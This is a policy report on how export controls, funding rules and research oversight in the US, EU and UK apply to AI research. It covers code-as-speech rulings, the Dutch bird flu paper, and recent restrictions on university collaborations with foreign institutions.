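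A similar case, *Junger v. Daley* (2000), produced a ruling that still stands. Peter Junger, who taught a course on computers and the law in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. Officials told him he could export a printed chapter of his textbook containing encryption code without a licence, but would need one for an electronic version if it contained controlled software. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The judges compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate.

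The judges did not decide whether the export rules were lawful. They sent the case back to be reconsidered because the government had just amended the rules. They said that national security could outweigh the interest in free speech, and that what a program does, as opposed to what it expresses, counts when a court weighs the government's reasons. But the government would have to show that the harm was real and that its rule would reduce that harm directly.

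A developer's paper and training code resemble Bernstein's paper and Junger's programs, and have a strong claim to protection. Model weights have a more doubtful claim. The Bernstein panel stressed that people write source code for other people to read, and in this respect weights are closer to object code. Neither case settled whether object code is protected.

The best reply is that researchers do communicate through weights. They share them so that others can repeat an experiment, look for hidden behaviour or study how a network represents a concept, which a written description alone would not allow. The judges in Junger also refused to deny protection to something merely because it has a practical function. This argument has some force for an academic group that posts a model with a paper about it, but much less for a company that sends secret weights to a single customer, because the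 company is not trying to tell the public anything.

Even if a court accepted that weights are speech, a licence requirement could survive. The government would need evidence about what the model could do, and it would have trouble defending the requirement if foreign developers had already posted comparable models, because the rule would then achieve little. Anyone challenging a requirement imposed by private letter could use the objections to official discretion in Bernstein's case. However, that opinion was withdrawn, so a court may find its reasoning persuasive but is not bound by it.

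### The Dutch bird flu paper

The Dutch government went further than the American government and applied export controls to a manuscript about a virus. Ron Fouchier's team at the Erasmus Medical Centre in Rotterdam had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, whose respiratory system resembles that of humans. Fouchier announced the result in September 2011 and submitted a paper, including the method, to the American journal Science.

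An American advisory board first recommended leaving out the details of the method, then changed its mind in March 2012, with a third of its members still opposed. The Dutch government then required an export permit. Enemark (2017), in *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations*, describes this as the first time anyone in Europe had needed one to submit a manuscript to an international journal. The virus was on the European Union's list of dual-use items, so officials reasoned that the method for making it was controlled technology and that emailing it to *Science* was an export. The maximum penalty for sending it without a permit was six years in prison or a fine of €78,000. Fouchier applied under protest, and the minister granted the permit on 27 April 2012.

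The medical centre argued that it should not have needed a permit, and the dispute went to court. The European rules exempted information "in the public domain" and "basic scientific research", and Fouchier relied on both exemptions. He said that other scientists had already described his methods and that his team only wanted to understand how the virus spreads.

On 20 September 2013 the District Court of Noord-Holland rejected both arguments. It read the exemptions narrowly because the regulation was meant to prevent the spread of weapons. The paper went beyond known methods by identifying the particular genetic changes needed, and the judges took the interest of the journal Science as a sign that the findings were new. The regulation defined basic research as work not primarily directed towards a practical aim. The court found that the research was not basic because it considered creating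 an airborne virus to be a practical aim. It added that scientists could not decide for themselves whether their research was basic, because this would weaken the state's duty under a United Nations resolution to prevent the spread of biological weapons.

In mid-2015 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal annulled that ruling without deciding whether the research was basic. Fouchier had applied for a permit and received it, so he had suffered no damage and no longer had a legal interest in the case. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity specialist, discussed the decision in The Trench's interview *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research*. He thought the judges had avoided the real question, and that a scientist who wanted an answer would have to go to court before applying for a permit. Most people assumed that the old practice continued. The government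 later told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that researchers must check before publishing whether they need a licence.

Fouchier would have had a much easier time under the American rules. The EAR treat a manuscript submitted to a journal as published, and they count applied research as fundamental if scientists ordinarily share such results. The district court read the European public domain exemption as protecting only what was already known, which makes it nearly useless to a scientist with new findings. The test of a practical aim is also hard to apply. Van der Bruggen pointed out that Fouchier sometimes called his work fundamental and at other times described it as a way to prevent bird flu or find vaccines, and many scientists would do the same in a grant application.

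If another court followed the 2013 ruling's reasoning, the exemptions would do little to help AI developers publish weights. A new model is not yet in the public domain, and building a working system can easily be described as a practical aim. But Fouchier needed a permit because his virus was on the control list. Weights would raise the same problem only if they were on the list themselves or counted as technology for a listed item, and most general models would meet neither condition. Dutch courts are also not bound by the 2013 reasoning, because the ruling was annulled.

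Enemark criticises the choice officials faced between allowing full publication and forbidding it, when nobody could measure the risks or benefits with any confidence. He proposes a permit for sending the complete findings to named scientists who need them. A developer could share model weights in this way, and the Commerce Department did something similar in June 2026 when it approved a list of organisations to use Anthropic's Mythos 5. Enemark admits that scientists would get less credit for a paper that few people could read. Model weights are also easy to copy, so the restriction would work only if everyone on the list kept them private.

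### Pressure to narrow the exemption

In 2025 and 2026, American politicians increasingly doubted that open research was safe when it involved China. Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (March 2026) traces the change to a January 2021 presidential memorandum on research security, which the Biden administration also carried out. House committees then published a series of reports on how partnerships with American universities might help the Chinese military.

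A recent case shows why the exemption troubles its critics. In February 2026 two committee chairmen wrote to NASA and the FBI about a Stanford professor who, according to a House report, had also held a post at a Chinese research centre on the US Entity List, a blacklist for exports. Of about 58 joint publications that acknowledged support from the US Energy Department, 31 were with that centre. The chairmen raised a possible violation of a law on how NASA spends its money. Writing an open paper with colleagues at a blacklisted institution does not necessarily break the EAR, because the regulations do not cover the results of such work.

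Two proposals would have reduced what researchers can do under the exemption:

- The Protecting American Research and Talent Act, introduced in both houses of Congress in September 2025, would deny federal money for fundamental research in collaboration with certain foreign institutions, including any Chinese university that supports national defence.
- A draft amendment to the defence bill for fiscal 2026 would have made universities keep track of researchers who had worked on dual-use controlled items for the Pentagon. If those researchers later worked for designated foreign organisations, the university would have had to tell the Commerce Department.

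Congress left the amendment out of the final law, and the first bill had not passed when Mayer Brown wrote. Neither would have changed the definition of fundamental research. The bill covers who funds a project, and the amendment covered where people went afterwards.

COGR, an association of research universities, defended the exemption in comments to BIS on a rule about advanced technologies. It accepted the need to protect sensitive work, but argued that the exemption supports innovation, national security, public health and the training of scientists. It also opposed a special licensing policy for foreign nationals working on quantum technology, which it expected to complicate compliance for research institutions.

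COGR's argument is fairly strong for AI, though its members have an interest in admitting foreign students and avoiding paperwork. Researchers who intend to publish a method will soon make it available to everyone, so keeping a Chinese student out of the laboratory delays China by a few months at most, and the laboratory loses a student. The argument is weaker for practical skill that never appears in a paper, such as how to keep a very large training run from failing. A visitor can take that skill home even if the laboratory publishes every result. The finding behind NSDD-189, that universities leaked little, also dates from when the rival was the Soviet Union, and Corson's panel could not have studied anything like today's research ties with China.

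So far the pressure has hardly changed the regulations. The definition of fundamental research in section 734.8 dates from June 2016, and Mayer Brown quoted it unchanged in March 2026. BIS has narrowed the separate rule on published information since 2016, but only for the gun files.

The government could shrink the exemption considerably without amending it, because researchers lose it when they accept certain restrictions. Mayer Brown expects more grants to require security plans, monitoring after the award and disclosures about staff. Those conditions alone would leave the exemption intact. But if an agency adds a right to block publication, or a clause that bars people of certain nationalities from the project, the results become subject to export controls as soon as the university signs the agreement.

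## Export licensing compared with research oversight

An export official decides whether a particular foreign recipient may have a technology. Research oversight is the general name for reviews by a university's ethics board, the agency that funds the work, the conference that might publish it or the company that built the model. These reviewers can stop or change an AI project, and they mostly ask whether researchers should do the work or release it, regardless of who would receive it.

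### The main forms of oversight

American universities need approval from an ethics board, or institutional review board, before they run federally funded studies on people. An AI project comes before the board if it uses volunteers or identifiable private data. A group that trains a model to find trucks in satellite pictures usually uses neither. Under federal regulations, board members also should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge as a risk of the research. A board reviewing a drone experiment therefore considers whether a drone might injure a volunteer, but not what an army might do with the results. In 2020 Stanford University added a separate review for grants from its AI institute, in which applicants had to describe how their project could harm society and how they would reduce the harm.

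Policies on dual-use research of concern address misuse, but only in biology. The United States adopted its first one in 2012, during the dispute over the Dutch bird flu paper. The university and the funding agency assess work on certain pathogens and toxins, and can require safeguards. A 2024 version encouraged, but did not require, institutions to watch for computer models that could help someone design dangerous organisms. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that version. These policies do not cover software for guiding drones or breaking into networks.

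Some AI conferences review the ethics of papers. At the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest in the field, a scientific reviewer who is worried about a paper can refer it to separate ethics reviewers, who advise the programme chairs. The conference's code of ethics excludes research whose main aim is to make weapons more lethal. By the time a paper is reviewed, though, the researchers have finished the work and may already have posted the paper online.

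Funders can refuse money or attach conditions to it. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, checks researchers' foreign ties using a table of risk factors. According to Hogan Lovells' *Department of War updates its research security decision matrix* (2026), officials do this for fundamental research proposals that they have already selected for possible funding. Under the department's guidance, officials cannot refuse funding based on joint papers and patents alone.

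Companies that build advanced models usually test them for dangerous abilities before release, under policies they write themselves. Their staff can examine a model far more closely than a licensing officer can, and they can consider harm to anyone, including Americans. But they work for a business that earns money when the model goes on sale.

### How the reviews differ

| Review | What starts it | When it happens | Main question | Who decides | What outsiders can see | Appeal |
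|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export licensing | A transfer that needs a licence | Before the transfer | May this recipient have the item for this use? | BIS or the State Department | The rules, but not individual applications | At BIS, a reply and then a formal appeal |
| Ethics board | A study with people or private data | Before the study | Are the risks to participants acceptable? | A university committee | Little | A reply to the board, but university officials cannot overrule a refusal |
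| Dual-use research policy | Work with certain pathogens or toxins | Before and during the work | Could someone misuse the results? | The university and the funder | The policy and few decisions | Depends on the funder |
| Conference ethics review | A reviewer's concern about a paper | After the work | Does the paper break the code of ethics? | The programme chairs | Accepted papers | Usually a reply, but no outside appeal |
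| Funder's conditions | A grant application | Before the money arrives, and sometimes later | Do the people and partners meet the conditions? | The agency's staff | The conditions and few decisions | Usually within the agency |
| Laboratory release review | A planned release | Before release | Is the model safe enough to release? | The company's managers | Whatever the company publishes | None for outsiders |

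Export licensing carries much heavier penalties than research oversight. Roth went to prison for exporting without a licence, whereas a researcher who ignores an ethics reviewer risks losing a grant, a publication or a job. Licensing officers can also consult intelligence agencies about a buyer, while a university committee has no way to find out whether a foreign laboratory secretly works for a missile maker.

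Licensing officers have much less reason than ethics reviewers to ask whether a project is worth doing. If a company wants to sell a surveillance system to a close ally, the officers consider the ally's reliability and the risk of diversion. An ethics reviewer could object that nobody should build the system, but few reviewers have the power to enforce that objection, because most see only a small part of the project or see it late.

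### A drone swarm for finding forest fires

A hypothetical group at an American university wants to use small drones to look for forest fires. Its software divides the ground among the drones, prevents collisions and rearranges the swarm when a drone fails. A Chinese doctoral student will write part of the code, and a laboratory in Brazil will help test it. The money comes from the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American university science, and nobody has asked the group to keep anything secret.

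The funder reviews the project first, when the group applies. NSF plans to make universities certify that the senior researchers will not work with any organisation on certain government lists. The Brazilian laboratory is on none of them, so the project passes. NSF grant rules also bar the group from spending the money on drones from certain foreign makers. Neither check covers the swarm's possible uses in war.

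A careful university will also send the project to its export control office before the student starts. The work is open, so the student can take part and the findings are exempt. The office has to review the project again if a defence contractor lends the group an export-controlled flight controller, or if the group wants to send a working controller to Brazil. It has no reason to stop the group from publishing a paper that explains the swarm, even though any army could read it.

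The ethics board might hear of the project a year later, when the group recruits volunteers to walk in the woods to test whether the drones can also find lost hikers. Board members would ask how close the drones fly to people and who keeps the video, but not whether soldiers could use the same software to find people who are hiding. The policy on dual-use biology does not apply because the project involves no pathogen.

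An ethics reviewer at the conference could raise this military use, but the rule on lethality does not exclude the paper because the research mainly aims to find fires. The reviewer could ask the authors to discuss misuse or hold back part of the code, but by then the student and the Brazilian partner will have been using that code for a year. If the group posts its code without submitting a paper, no conference reviewer sees it. A company might review such software before releasing it, but most university groups have no equivalent process.

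Suppose that a county sheriff then downloads the software and uses it to follow people home from a demonstration, or that someone in Ohio uses it to fly explosives into an electricity substation. Export officials would have had nothing to license, because no item left the country and no foreign national received it. The ethics board approved only the walk in the woods, and the funder checked the partners. The conference reviewers could have considered these uses in advance, but only if one of them had thought of them. Police, courts and aviation regulators could act against the sheriff or the bomber, but probably only afterwards.

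### When one review helps another

An export officer sometimes notices a problem that the ethics board had no reason to look for. In the drone project, the officer would ask who will receive the controller and what they will do with it. If the Brazilian laboratory turned out to belong to a maker of armed drones, the officer could tell the head of department, who could ask whether the university still wanted to be involved. The ethics board would not have found this out, because the laboratory's ownership does not affect the safety of volunteers.

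Export offices are well placed to help research reviewers because universities already rely on them for information about foreign partners. In a notice about the NSF policy, North Dakota State University tells researchers to contact the Export Control Office to review their collaborators and foreign posts (NDSU, 2026). In turn, a conference or funding reviewer who learns that a sponsor can veto publication could warn the export office that the project may have lost its exemption.

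This cooperation depends largely on whether staff in the offices talk to each other. An export officer who concludes that a project needs no licence has done what the law requires, and may close the file without mentioning an ethical worry to anyone.

### Withholding a dangerous result

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had made the discoveries separately while testing unreleased models, and they told the US government first. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods, although they do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public.

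Most ethics reviewers would probably approve of this caution, because publishing the methods at once would help attackers before banks and software makers could replace the weak algorithms. But export law's exemption for published work does not cover a secret method, and the Commerce Control List includes products designed to defeat encryption and the technology needed to develop them. The companies could therefore need a licence to explain an unpublished method to a foreign engineer who has to repair the affected software, although they would not need one to publish it for everyone, including foreign intelligence services.

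No export licence is publicly known to have played a part in this case. A licence exception might cover many private conversations with foreign engineers, and a purely mathematical description might not match any entry on the control list. The companies may also have treated the work as proprietary from the start, in which case withholding it did not change its legal status.

If a university group that had meant to publish an attack decided to keep it secret for good, explaining it to a new doctoral student from India could become a deemed export. If the group planned to publish after software makers had fixed the problem, it could argue that it still intended to publish and that the exemption still applied. BIS expressly accepts a short delay to protect a patent, but the regulations are less clear about a delay to protect the public.

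The same difficulty arises if a conference reviewer advises the drone group to give its code only to researchers it has vetted. This advice is sensible, but code with restricted distribution probably no longer counts as published, so the group would have to check whether it needed a licence for each foreign recipient. Posting everything publicly could be less work and, for code under the EAR, legally safer.

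This conflict rarely affects unlisted AI software. It matters most for results such as codebreaking methods, which are on control lists because they are dangerous. Those are also the results that a good ethics reviewer is most likely to want withheld. BIS could reduce the conflict by stating that researchers keep the exemption if they delay publication for safety reasons, and by creating a licence exception for disclosing a flaw to the people who have to fix it.

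### When controls exclude the reviewers

Export controls can also prevent oversight by excluding the people who would carry it out. The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 initially barred Anthropic's foreign employees from both models, whether they sold the models or tested their safety. Under the order's wording, Anthropic would also have needed a licence to let Britain's AI Security Institute retest Fable 5's safeguards, while officials and the company disagreed about whether those safeguards worked.

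Officials have some reason to be careful about testers, who may receive a version without safeguards that is more useful to a spy than the public product. But testers are few and known by name, so they are much easier to license than millions of customers. The Commerce Department could have approved testers on the first day, just as two weeks later it approved organisations using Mythos 5.

### When the partner sets off the review

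Officials increasingly review a project because of who the foreign partner is, without examining the technology. They use lists of restricted parties, meaning organisations with which the government limits dealings or funded research. BIS keeps one, the Entity List, and the Pentagon keeps another under section 1286 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2019. The Pentagon's list names foreign institutions that, in the department's view, raise the risk of others misappropriating research funded by the US government. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Research-Security Audits at 30 Academic Institutions* gives the total as 130 institutions, all in China, Russia and Iran, after an update on 23 July 2026. The update added prominent civilian universities, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq (2026).

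Politicians who favour this approach argue that the exemption for fundamental research is too broad. The Independent's *Pentagon-funded research at colleges has aided the Chinese military* (2025) describes a report by House Republicans, who counted 1,400 papers published between June 2023 and June 2025 that acknowledged Pentagon funding and involved Chinese partners. More than half involved organisations connected to China's defence research and industry, and AI was among the fields covered. Some Pentagon officials had argued that research should stay open as long as it was neither controlled nor classified. The count shows how common such partnerships were, but not how much the Chinese military learned from them beyond what the published papers contained.

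Congress has begun to restrict funding for some research collaborations. Under the defence acts for fiscal 2025 and 2026, the Pentagon may not give a university a grant specifically to do fundamental research with an academic institution on the section 1286 list or with that institution's employees. An assistant secretary can waive the ban case by case for national security reasons. Without a waiver, an American professor cannot use a Pentagon grant to write an open paper on image recognition with a colleague at a listed Chinese university, even if the EAR allow the paper.

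#### The Pentagon's audits

On 17 August 2026, the Pentagon ordered 30 universities, including Harvard, MIT and Berkeley, to audit their foreign collaborations and report back within two weeks. They had to assess whether the collaborations exposed sensitive or export-controlled research and plan how to reduce the risk, including by ending "problematic" partnerships. A university that did not comply could lose federal research money.

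Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education, which represents university presidents, objected that the Pentagon had implied wrongdoing without evidence. She told the Los Angeles Times, in *Pentagon orders audit of 30 universities' partnerships with foreign institutions* (2026), that the council helped create the list during Trump's first term and that most of the council's members had since moved away from the institutions on it. She feared that officials would hold universities responsible for partnerships that began before the list existed.

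The Pentagon announced on 19 October that all 30 universities had dealt with the ties it was concerned about. Military Times' *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (2026) reports more than 80 "termination-related actions", or about three per university. Some were precautionary and involved organisations that were not on the list. The department's announcement, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Announces Research Security Mitigation Results From Academic Institutions* (2026), does not describe the projects, so outsiders cannot tell how many involved AI or how many gave a foreign army anything useful.

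The audits were much faster than most export licensing and reached open research that no licensing officer would have seen. But a university with two weeks to save its funding has a strong incentive to end a partnership before investigating it properly, and the precautionary terminations may partly reflect this. A professor whose university ends a collaboration as a precaution may also have nobody in government to appeal to, whereas a company can appeal if BIS refuses it a licence.

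#### The planned NSF ban

NSF announced its ban in a letter of 8 July 2026, *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*, but the ban was not yet in force in early December. It would stop researchers from using NSF money to work with restricted parties or their employees. Senior researchers on a grant would not be allowed to hold posts at these organisations or receive research support from them during the grant. They and their university would have to certify this when applying.

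Until then NSF had considered such partnerships case by case. In 2024 Rebecca Keiser, then its chief of research security and now its chief of staff, argued that the United States could not lead in science if it was fixated on zero risk (Mervis 2026, *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*). The July letter rejects that approach for restricted parties and treats safeguards on joint projects as insufficient.

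Ohio State University's *NSF announces intent to prohibit funds used on select restricted party lists* counts 12 government lists covered by the ban. They include Commerce Department lists, so a company that BIS listed to stop it from buying chips could also become a forbidden partner for a pure mathematics project. The letter does not define "research collaboration". The law firm Steptoe, in an alert on Mondaq (2026), advises universities to consider joint papers, visiting scholars and shared data. A university that knowingly or recklessly makes a false certification could face penalties under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government.

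NSF received more than 3,000 comments on its wider grant rules and published a revised draft in October. According to FASEB (2026), a federation of biological societies, the revision keeps the ban but ties it to specific lists and protects attendance at international conferences where scientists exchange information openly. FASEB is still unhappy with the appeals process for terminated grants. Appeals go to staff who had no part in the original decision, but NSF's chief science officer makes the final decision, and FASEB wants an official outside that chain to make it. *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that other research organisations still warn that the restrictions could discourage useful partnerships.

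#### The federal grant rule

On 29 May 2026, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed a rule that would extend review of partners across the government. Section 200.220 of the rule, which the American Council on Education (2026) cites in comments to NSF, would prohibit using federal funds for "covered foreign collaborations". According to the University of Michigan, the rule would also require senior political appointees to review all discretionary grants before agencies issue them.

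This combination of reviews would be unusual. A political appointee could consider the purpose of a project, which an export officer seldom does, but might know nothing about drones or machine learning. The AAU (2026), which represents 69 leading US research universities, objected in its comments that the rule would bring politics into decisions about scientific merit and undermine international collaboration. Its members depend on federal grants, so they have a stake in the result.

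OMB wanted its grantmaking rule to take effect on 1 October. Congress blocked it until 11 December through a temporary spending law, which the President signed on 2 September. AIP's *Congress Delays OMB Grantmaking Rule with Stopgap Funding Bill* (2026) reports that Russ Vought, OMB's director, then delayed it until at least 1 January 2027. The rule was still not final in late November, when FASEB sent its comments to NSF. A separate Senate bill, the *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act*, would write a similar ban into law for all federally funded research.

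Like end-use controls, a ban on certain partners needs no technical description of AI, but it is a crude test of military risk. If the drone group replaced its Brazilian partner with a listed Chinese university, NSF would refuse to fund the project even if the research had no apparent military use. Yet NSF would fund work with the Brazilian laboratory even if that laboratory secretly supplied an army. A private donor could fund either project, since these bans restrict only federal money.

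### Effects on collaboration

In March 2026, the AI conference NeurIPS faced a backlash over a handbook clause refusing papers from anyone on the US Treasury's main sanctions list, or anyone it reasonably believed to represent or be affiliated with them. Baptista reports in *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers from US-sanctioned entities* that the policy effectively excluded Huawei, a former sponsor of the conference. The China Association for Science and Technology stopped paying for scholars to attend and said it would no longer count NeurIPS papers when awarding funding.

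NeurIPS apologised that Friday, blaming a miscommunication with its lawyers, and clarified the text. By then the China Computer Federation had asked Chinese researchers to stop submitting papers and providing services to the conference, according to *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy*, a report in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times. Those services include reviewing, so if many Chinese scientists had refused, NeurIPS would have had fewer people to notice a dangerous paper.

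In 2019, after BIS put Huawei on the Entity List, the engineering society IEEE, which runs many computing conferences, similarly stopped Huawei employees from reviewing papers. It reversed the decision within days, after the Commerce Department clarified the rules. In both cases, an organisation with little experience of export control law restricted more than it needed to.

When BIS extended some of its restrictions in September 2025 to companies partly owned by restricted parties, three university associations warned in a joint letter, published by the AAU, that their members would turn down good partners whose ownership they could not verify. The associations also expected universities to apply for licences they did not need. BIS suspended the rule for a year in November 2025, so there was little time for either effect to appear.

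Better evidence comes from an earlier crackdown in 2018, when the National Institutes of Health, which funds American medical research, began to investigate scientists for undisclosed foreign ties. Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) compared the publications of American scientists who had collaborators in China with those of American scientists who had collaborators in other countries. The first group's productivity fell relative to the second's, especially when the measure included the impact of the papers. The study covers medicine and biology, and the scientists faced investigations rather than a list of forbidden partners, so the effect on AI research could be larger or smaller.

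R&D World cites a 2023 study in which 65 per cent of researchers were worried about collaborating with China. The figure appears to come from Yu Xie and colleagues' survey of scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, who have more reason to worry than most other scientists there.

The government knows little about the effects of its rules. Jason Day, a Pentagon official, told a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Assessing Research Security Efforts in Higher Education* (2025) that there was an urgent need to understand the impact of research security policies. The audits could have supplied some evidence of that impact if the Pentagon had published what kinds of research the 80 terminated relationships involved and what risk it saw in each.

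## Controls on technology transfer in the EU, the United Kingdom and China

An American university may need an export licence before it lets a Chinese doctoral student on its own campus read controlled source code. A university in the EU or the United Kingdom usually does not, although it may need one to send its own paper to a foreign journal. The United Kingdom also vets many foreign researchers before they start work, and China has used its export controls to keep foreign companies from acquiring AI developed in China.

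### The EU's list

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) governs exports of dual-use items from all 27 member states. Items listed in its Annex I need a licence to leave the EU, and a few especially sensitive ones also need a licence to move between member states. National authorities decide on licence applications, and each member state controls military items under its own law. Standing EU-wide licences cover many exports to close partners such as the United States. According to the European Commission's *Report highlights EU’s continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026), member states authorised dual-use exports worth €77.6 billion in 2024, or 3 per cent of all goods exported from the EU.

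The Commission updates the EU dual-use control list about once a year, mostly to adopt controls agreed by governments in the Wassenaar Arrangement and similar groups. In November 2025 it also added items that opposition within Wassenaar had blocked, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*.

The entries that name AI are for hardware. The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2021/1700* (2021), a guide for universities and research institutes, has a row for AI and machine learning that lists neural network chips, neural computers and electronic components. MLex's *EU’s dual-use goods export-control list updated to include new technologies* includes AI processors among the subjects of the 2025 update. The newest version of the list took effect on 20 November 2026. AEB's *Check your material master*, a summary by a trade software firm, describes additions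 such as more types of integrated circuit, chip-making equipment and some information security libraries. None of these summaries mentions an entry for AI models or AI software in general.

As in the United States, an AI product can still match an entry that officials wrote for something else. The Commission's examples of research that might need a licence include an autonomous underwater vessel that collects scientific data and a camera for monitoring crops. Both have peaceful purposes, but their classification depends only on technical features.

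### European end-use controls

A product that is not on any control list can still need an export licence because of its intended use. Under Article 4 of the Regulation, this applies if the product is or may be intended for weapons of mass destruction, for military use in a country under an arms embargo, or as a part for illegally exported military equipment. The national authority can impose the requirement by informing the exporter, and an exporter who already knows of such a use must report it. Some governments, including those of Belgium's Flemish and Walloon regions, require a licence as soon as a firm has grounds for suspecting one of these uses (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026).

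The military part of Article 4 is narrow, because the Regulation defines military use mainly as building an item into a weapon or using it to develop or make one. If a French company sold a language model for planning supplies to the army of a country under an arms embargo, the sale might well fall outside the definition.

Article 5 covers unlisted cyber-surveillance products that are specially designed to monitor people covertly through information and telecommunication systems. Exporting them can require a licence if there is a link to internal repression or serious violations of human rights. An AI tool that picks out dissidents from intercepted messages could be covered even if no army ever used it. Article 9 lets a member state control other unlisted items for reasons of public security or human rights. European licensing officers may therefore have to consider what a government will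 do to its own citizens, which is closer to a question of research ethics than of military advantage.

### Sending knowledge abroad and sharing it at home

The EU's definition of an export includes emailing software or technology out of the Union, describing technology over the telephone to someone outside it, and making software or technology available electronically to someone outside it. The rule on making material available is stricter than the American rule, which does not treat access as a release if no one uses it. A laboratory in Paris has arguably exported controlled code as soon as it gives a researcher in India the password to the folder containing it.

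The phrase "making available" may also matter for AI models that people use over the internet. A user who sends prompts to a server in Paris never receives the model, but "making available" is broader than sending. A European authority that wanted to treat such access as an export would have a somewhat stronger textual argument than the US Commerce Department had in June 2026. It would still need a list entry or an end-use control that applied to the model.

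Inside the EU, a visiting researcher from another country can generally use controlled technology without a licence. The export happens when the visitor takes the technology home or keeps access to it from there, so someone has to apply for a licence beforehand. The European Commission notes, however, that sanctions may forbid the collaboration, that some national laws restrict technical assistance, and that the Regulation lets authorities require a licence for helping a temporary visitor with one of the weapons-related uses in Article 4.

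Universities can therefore run mixed-nationality research groups with much less paperwork than in the United States. But the control comes too late to cover what visitors learn during their stay. A university can take back the laptop of a visitor who has worked with the code for two years, but the visitor still leaves with that knowledge.

### Which research is exempt in the EU

The EU exempts "basic scientific research", meaning work done principally to learn about fundamental principles and not primarily for a practical aim. Unlike the American exemption, the EU's depends on the purpose of the research, so an openly published project may not qualify.

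The Commission suggests judging whether research is basic partly by its technology readiness level, a scale from 1 to 9 that NASA devised for how close a technology is to practical use. Results from levels 1 and 2 generally count as basic research, levels 3 and 4 require a case-by-case decision, and anything above 4 does not qualify. Industry funding suggests that the research may not be basic, especially if the company can review drafts or reserve the results. Much AI research would be hard to classify as basic on this scale, because researchers often test a new method by building a system that performs a task.

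The exemption also covers only technology, not software. If a group's training code matched an entry on the list, the group could not exempt it by showing that the project was pure science. The group would need another ground, such as the code already being in the public domain.

The public-domain exemption covers only information that is already in the public domain. Under the Commission's guidance, an intention to publish does not meet that condition, so publishing listed technology can require a licence. In one example, a researcher wants to publish an article with controlled details of signal analysers in an American journal. The EU's standing licence for exports to the United States does not cover this, because the researcher knows that people everywhere will read the article. The researcher can remove the controlled passages, restrict access to them or apply for a licence. A Dutch court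 took a similar view of the public domain in the bird flu case.

Developers who share model weights only with approved people would fail the European test too, because the Commission does not regard information as public if its owner decides case by case who may have it. Charging a fee or requiring registration is acceptable as long as anyone can pay or register.

These strict rules affect few AI papers because they apply only to listed technology. For most of the list, they cover only the particular information responsible for reaching a controlled level of performance. A paper on a better way to train image classifiers will normally contain no such information. The European Commission also notes that all of a sensitive paper will rarely meet the threshold for control, so researchers may be able to publish most of it freely.

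### Universities as their own reviewers

The 2021 recommendation is mainly about how a research organisation should find its own export-control problems. It is not binding, although the duty to obtain licences is. The Commission advises universities to:

- appoint at least one person to handle export compliance, with direct access to senior management;
- make project leaders responsible for identifying sensitive work and checking partners;
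- add export checks to existing procedures for contracts, publications, travel, visitors and hiring;
- keep records, audit the system and let staff report mistakes without fear.

The guide's warning signs include a partner that has no visible record in the field, demands unusual secrecy, or asks for performance far beyond what the stated purpose needs. A university that followed this advice would review a project when applying for funding, during the work and afterwards. The first review would come much earlier than most export officials see a project. These reviews resemble research oversight, but the Commission distinguishes researchers' legal duties from their ethical concerns. It says that the two may overlap, but that good motives do not change an item's classification.

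How well this works depends on the institution, and the Commission says European research organisations vary significantly in their experience. The Commission is now evaluating the whole Regulation, and a targeted consultation for the evaluation ran until 11 September 2026. The Ministry for Foreign Affairs of Finland's *EU opens targeted consultation to evaluate Dual-Use Regulation* lists international research collaboration among the consultation's subjects.

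### Export controls on British research

British rules resemble the EU's because Britain kept much of the EU's dual-use law after leaving. According to the UK government's *Export controls applying to academic research*, researchers may need a licence if their technology or software is linked to an item on the control lists. They may also need one if they know, suspect or have been told by officials that the recipient will use the technology or software for weapons of mass destruction. The maximum penalty for breaking the rules is ten years in prison.

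According to the guidance, the UK has no deemed exports, so the recipient's nationality does not matter when a transfer takes place entirely within the country. The main exception is the end-use control on weapons of mass destruction. The University of Reading's *Export Controls* warns staff that this control also applies within the UK, and so to what overseas students learn on a course.

Britain also exempts basic scientific research, and treats technology readiness levels 1 to 3 as the most likely to qualify. It is slightly more generous to academics than the Commission, because it counts in a project's favour if the only planned output is a peer-reviewed journal article. But the exemption never covers technology on the military list, because the government considers such technology to have a specific application by definition. British universities therefore cannot use the exemption for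 open research on military technology, although American universities can sometimes use the equivalent US exemption.

A British researcher also needs a licence to send controlled work abroad for peer review, but the requirement ends once the paper is published. Requiring a licence to show a draft to one foreign reviewer, when anyone can read the paper after publication, makes sense only if the application gives export officials a chance to object beforehand. But according to the same guidance, the government does not aim to vet scientific papers.

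### The vetting of foreign researchers

Britain instead screens foreign students and researchers through immigration law. Under the Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS), many of them need a certificate from the Foreign Office before they begin study or research in a sensitive subject. The scheme is meant to keep knowledge from reaching foreign programmes for weapons of mass destruction or advanced conventional military technology.

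The EU's guidance mentions artificial intelligence only as a field in which researchers might encounter controlled hardware. The UK government's *Immigration Rules Appendix ATAS* lists AI as a subject in its own right, for research degrees and research posts but not for taught master's courses. Citizens of 38 countries are exempt from the scheme, including the United States, Japan, South Korea and every EU member state, but citizens of China, India, Iran and Brazil are not.

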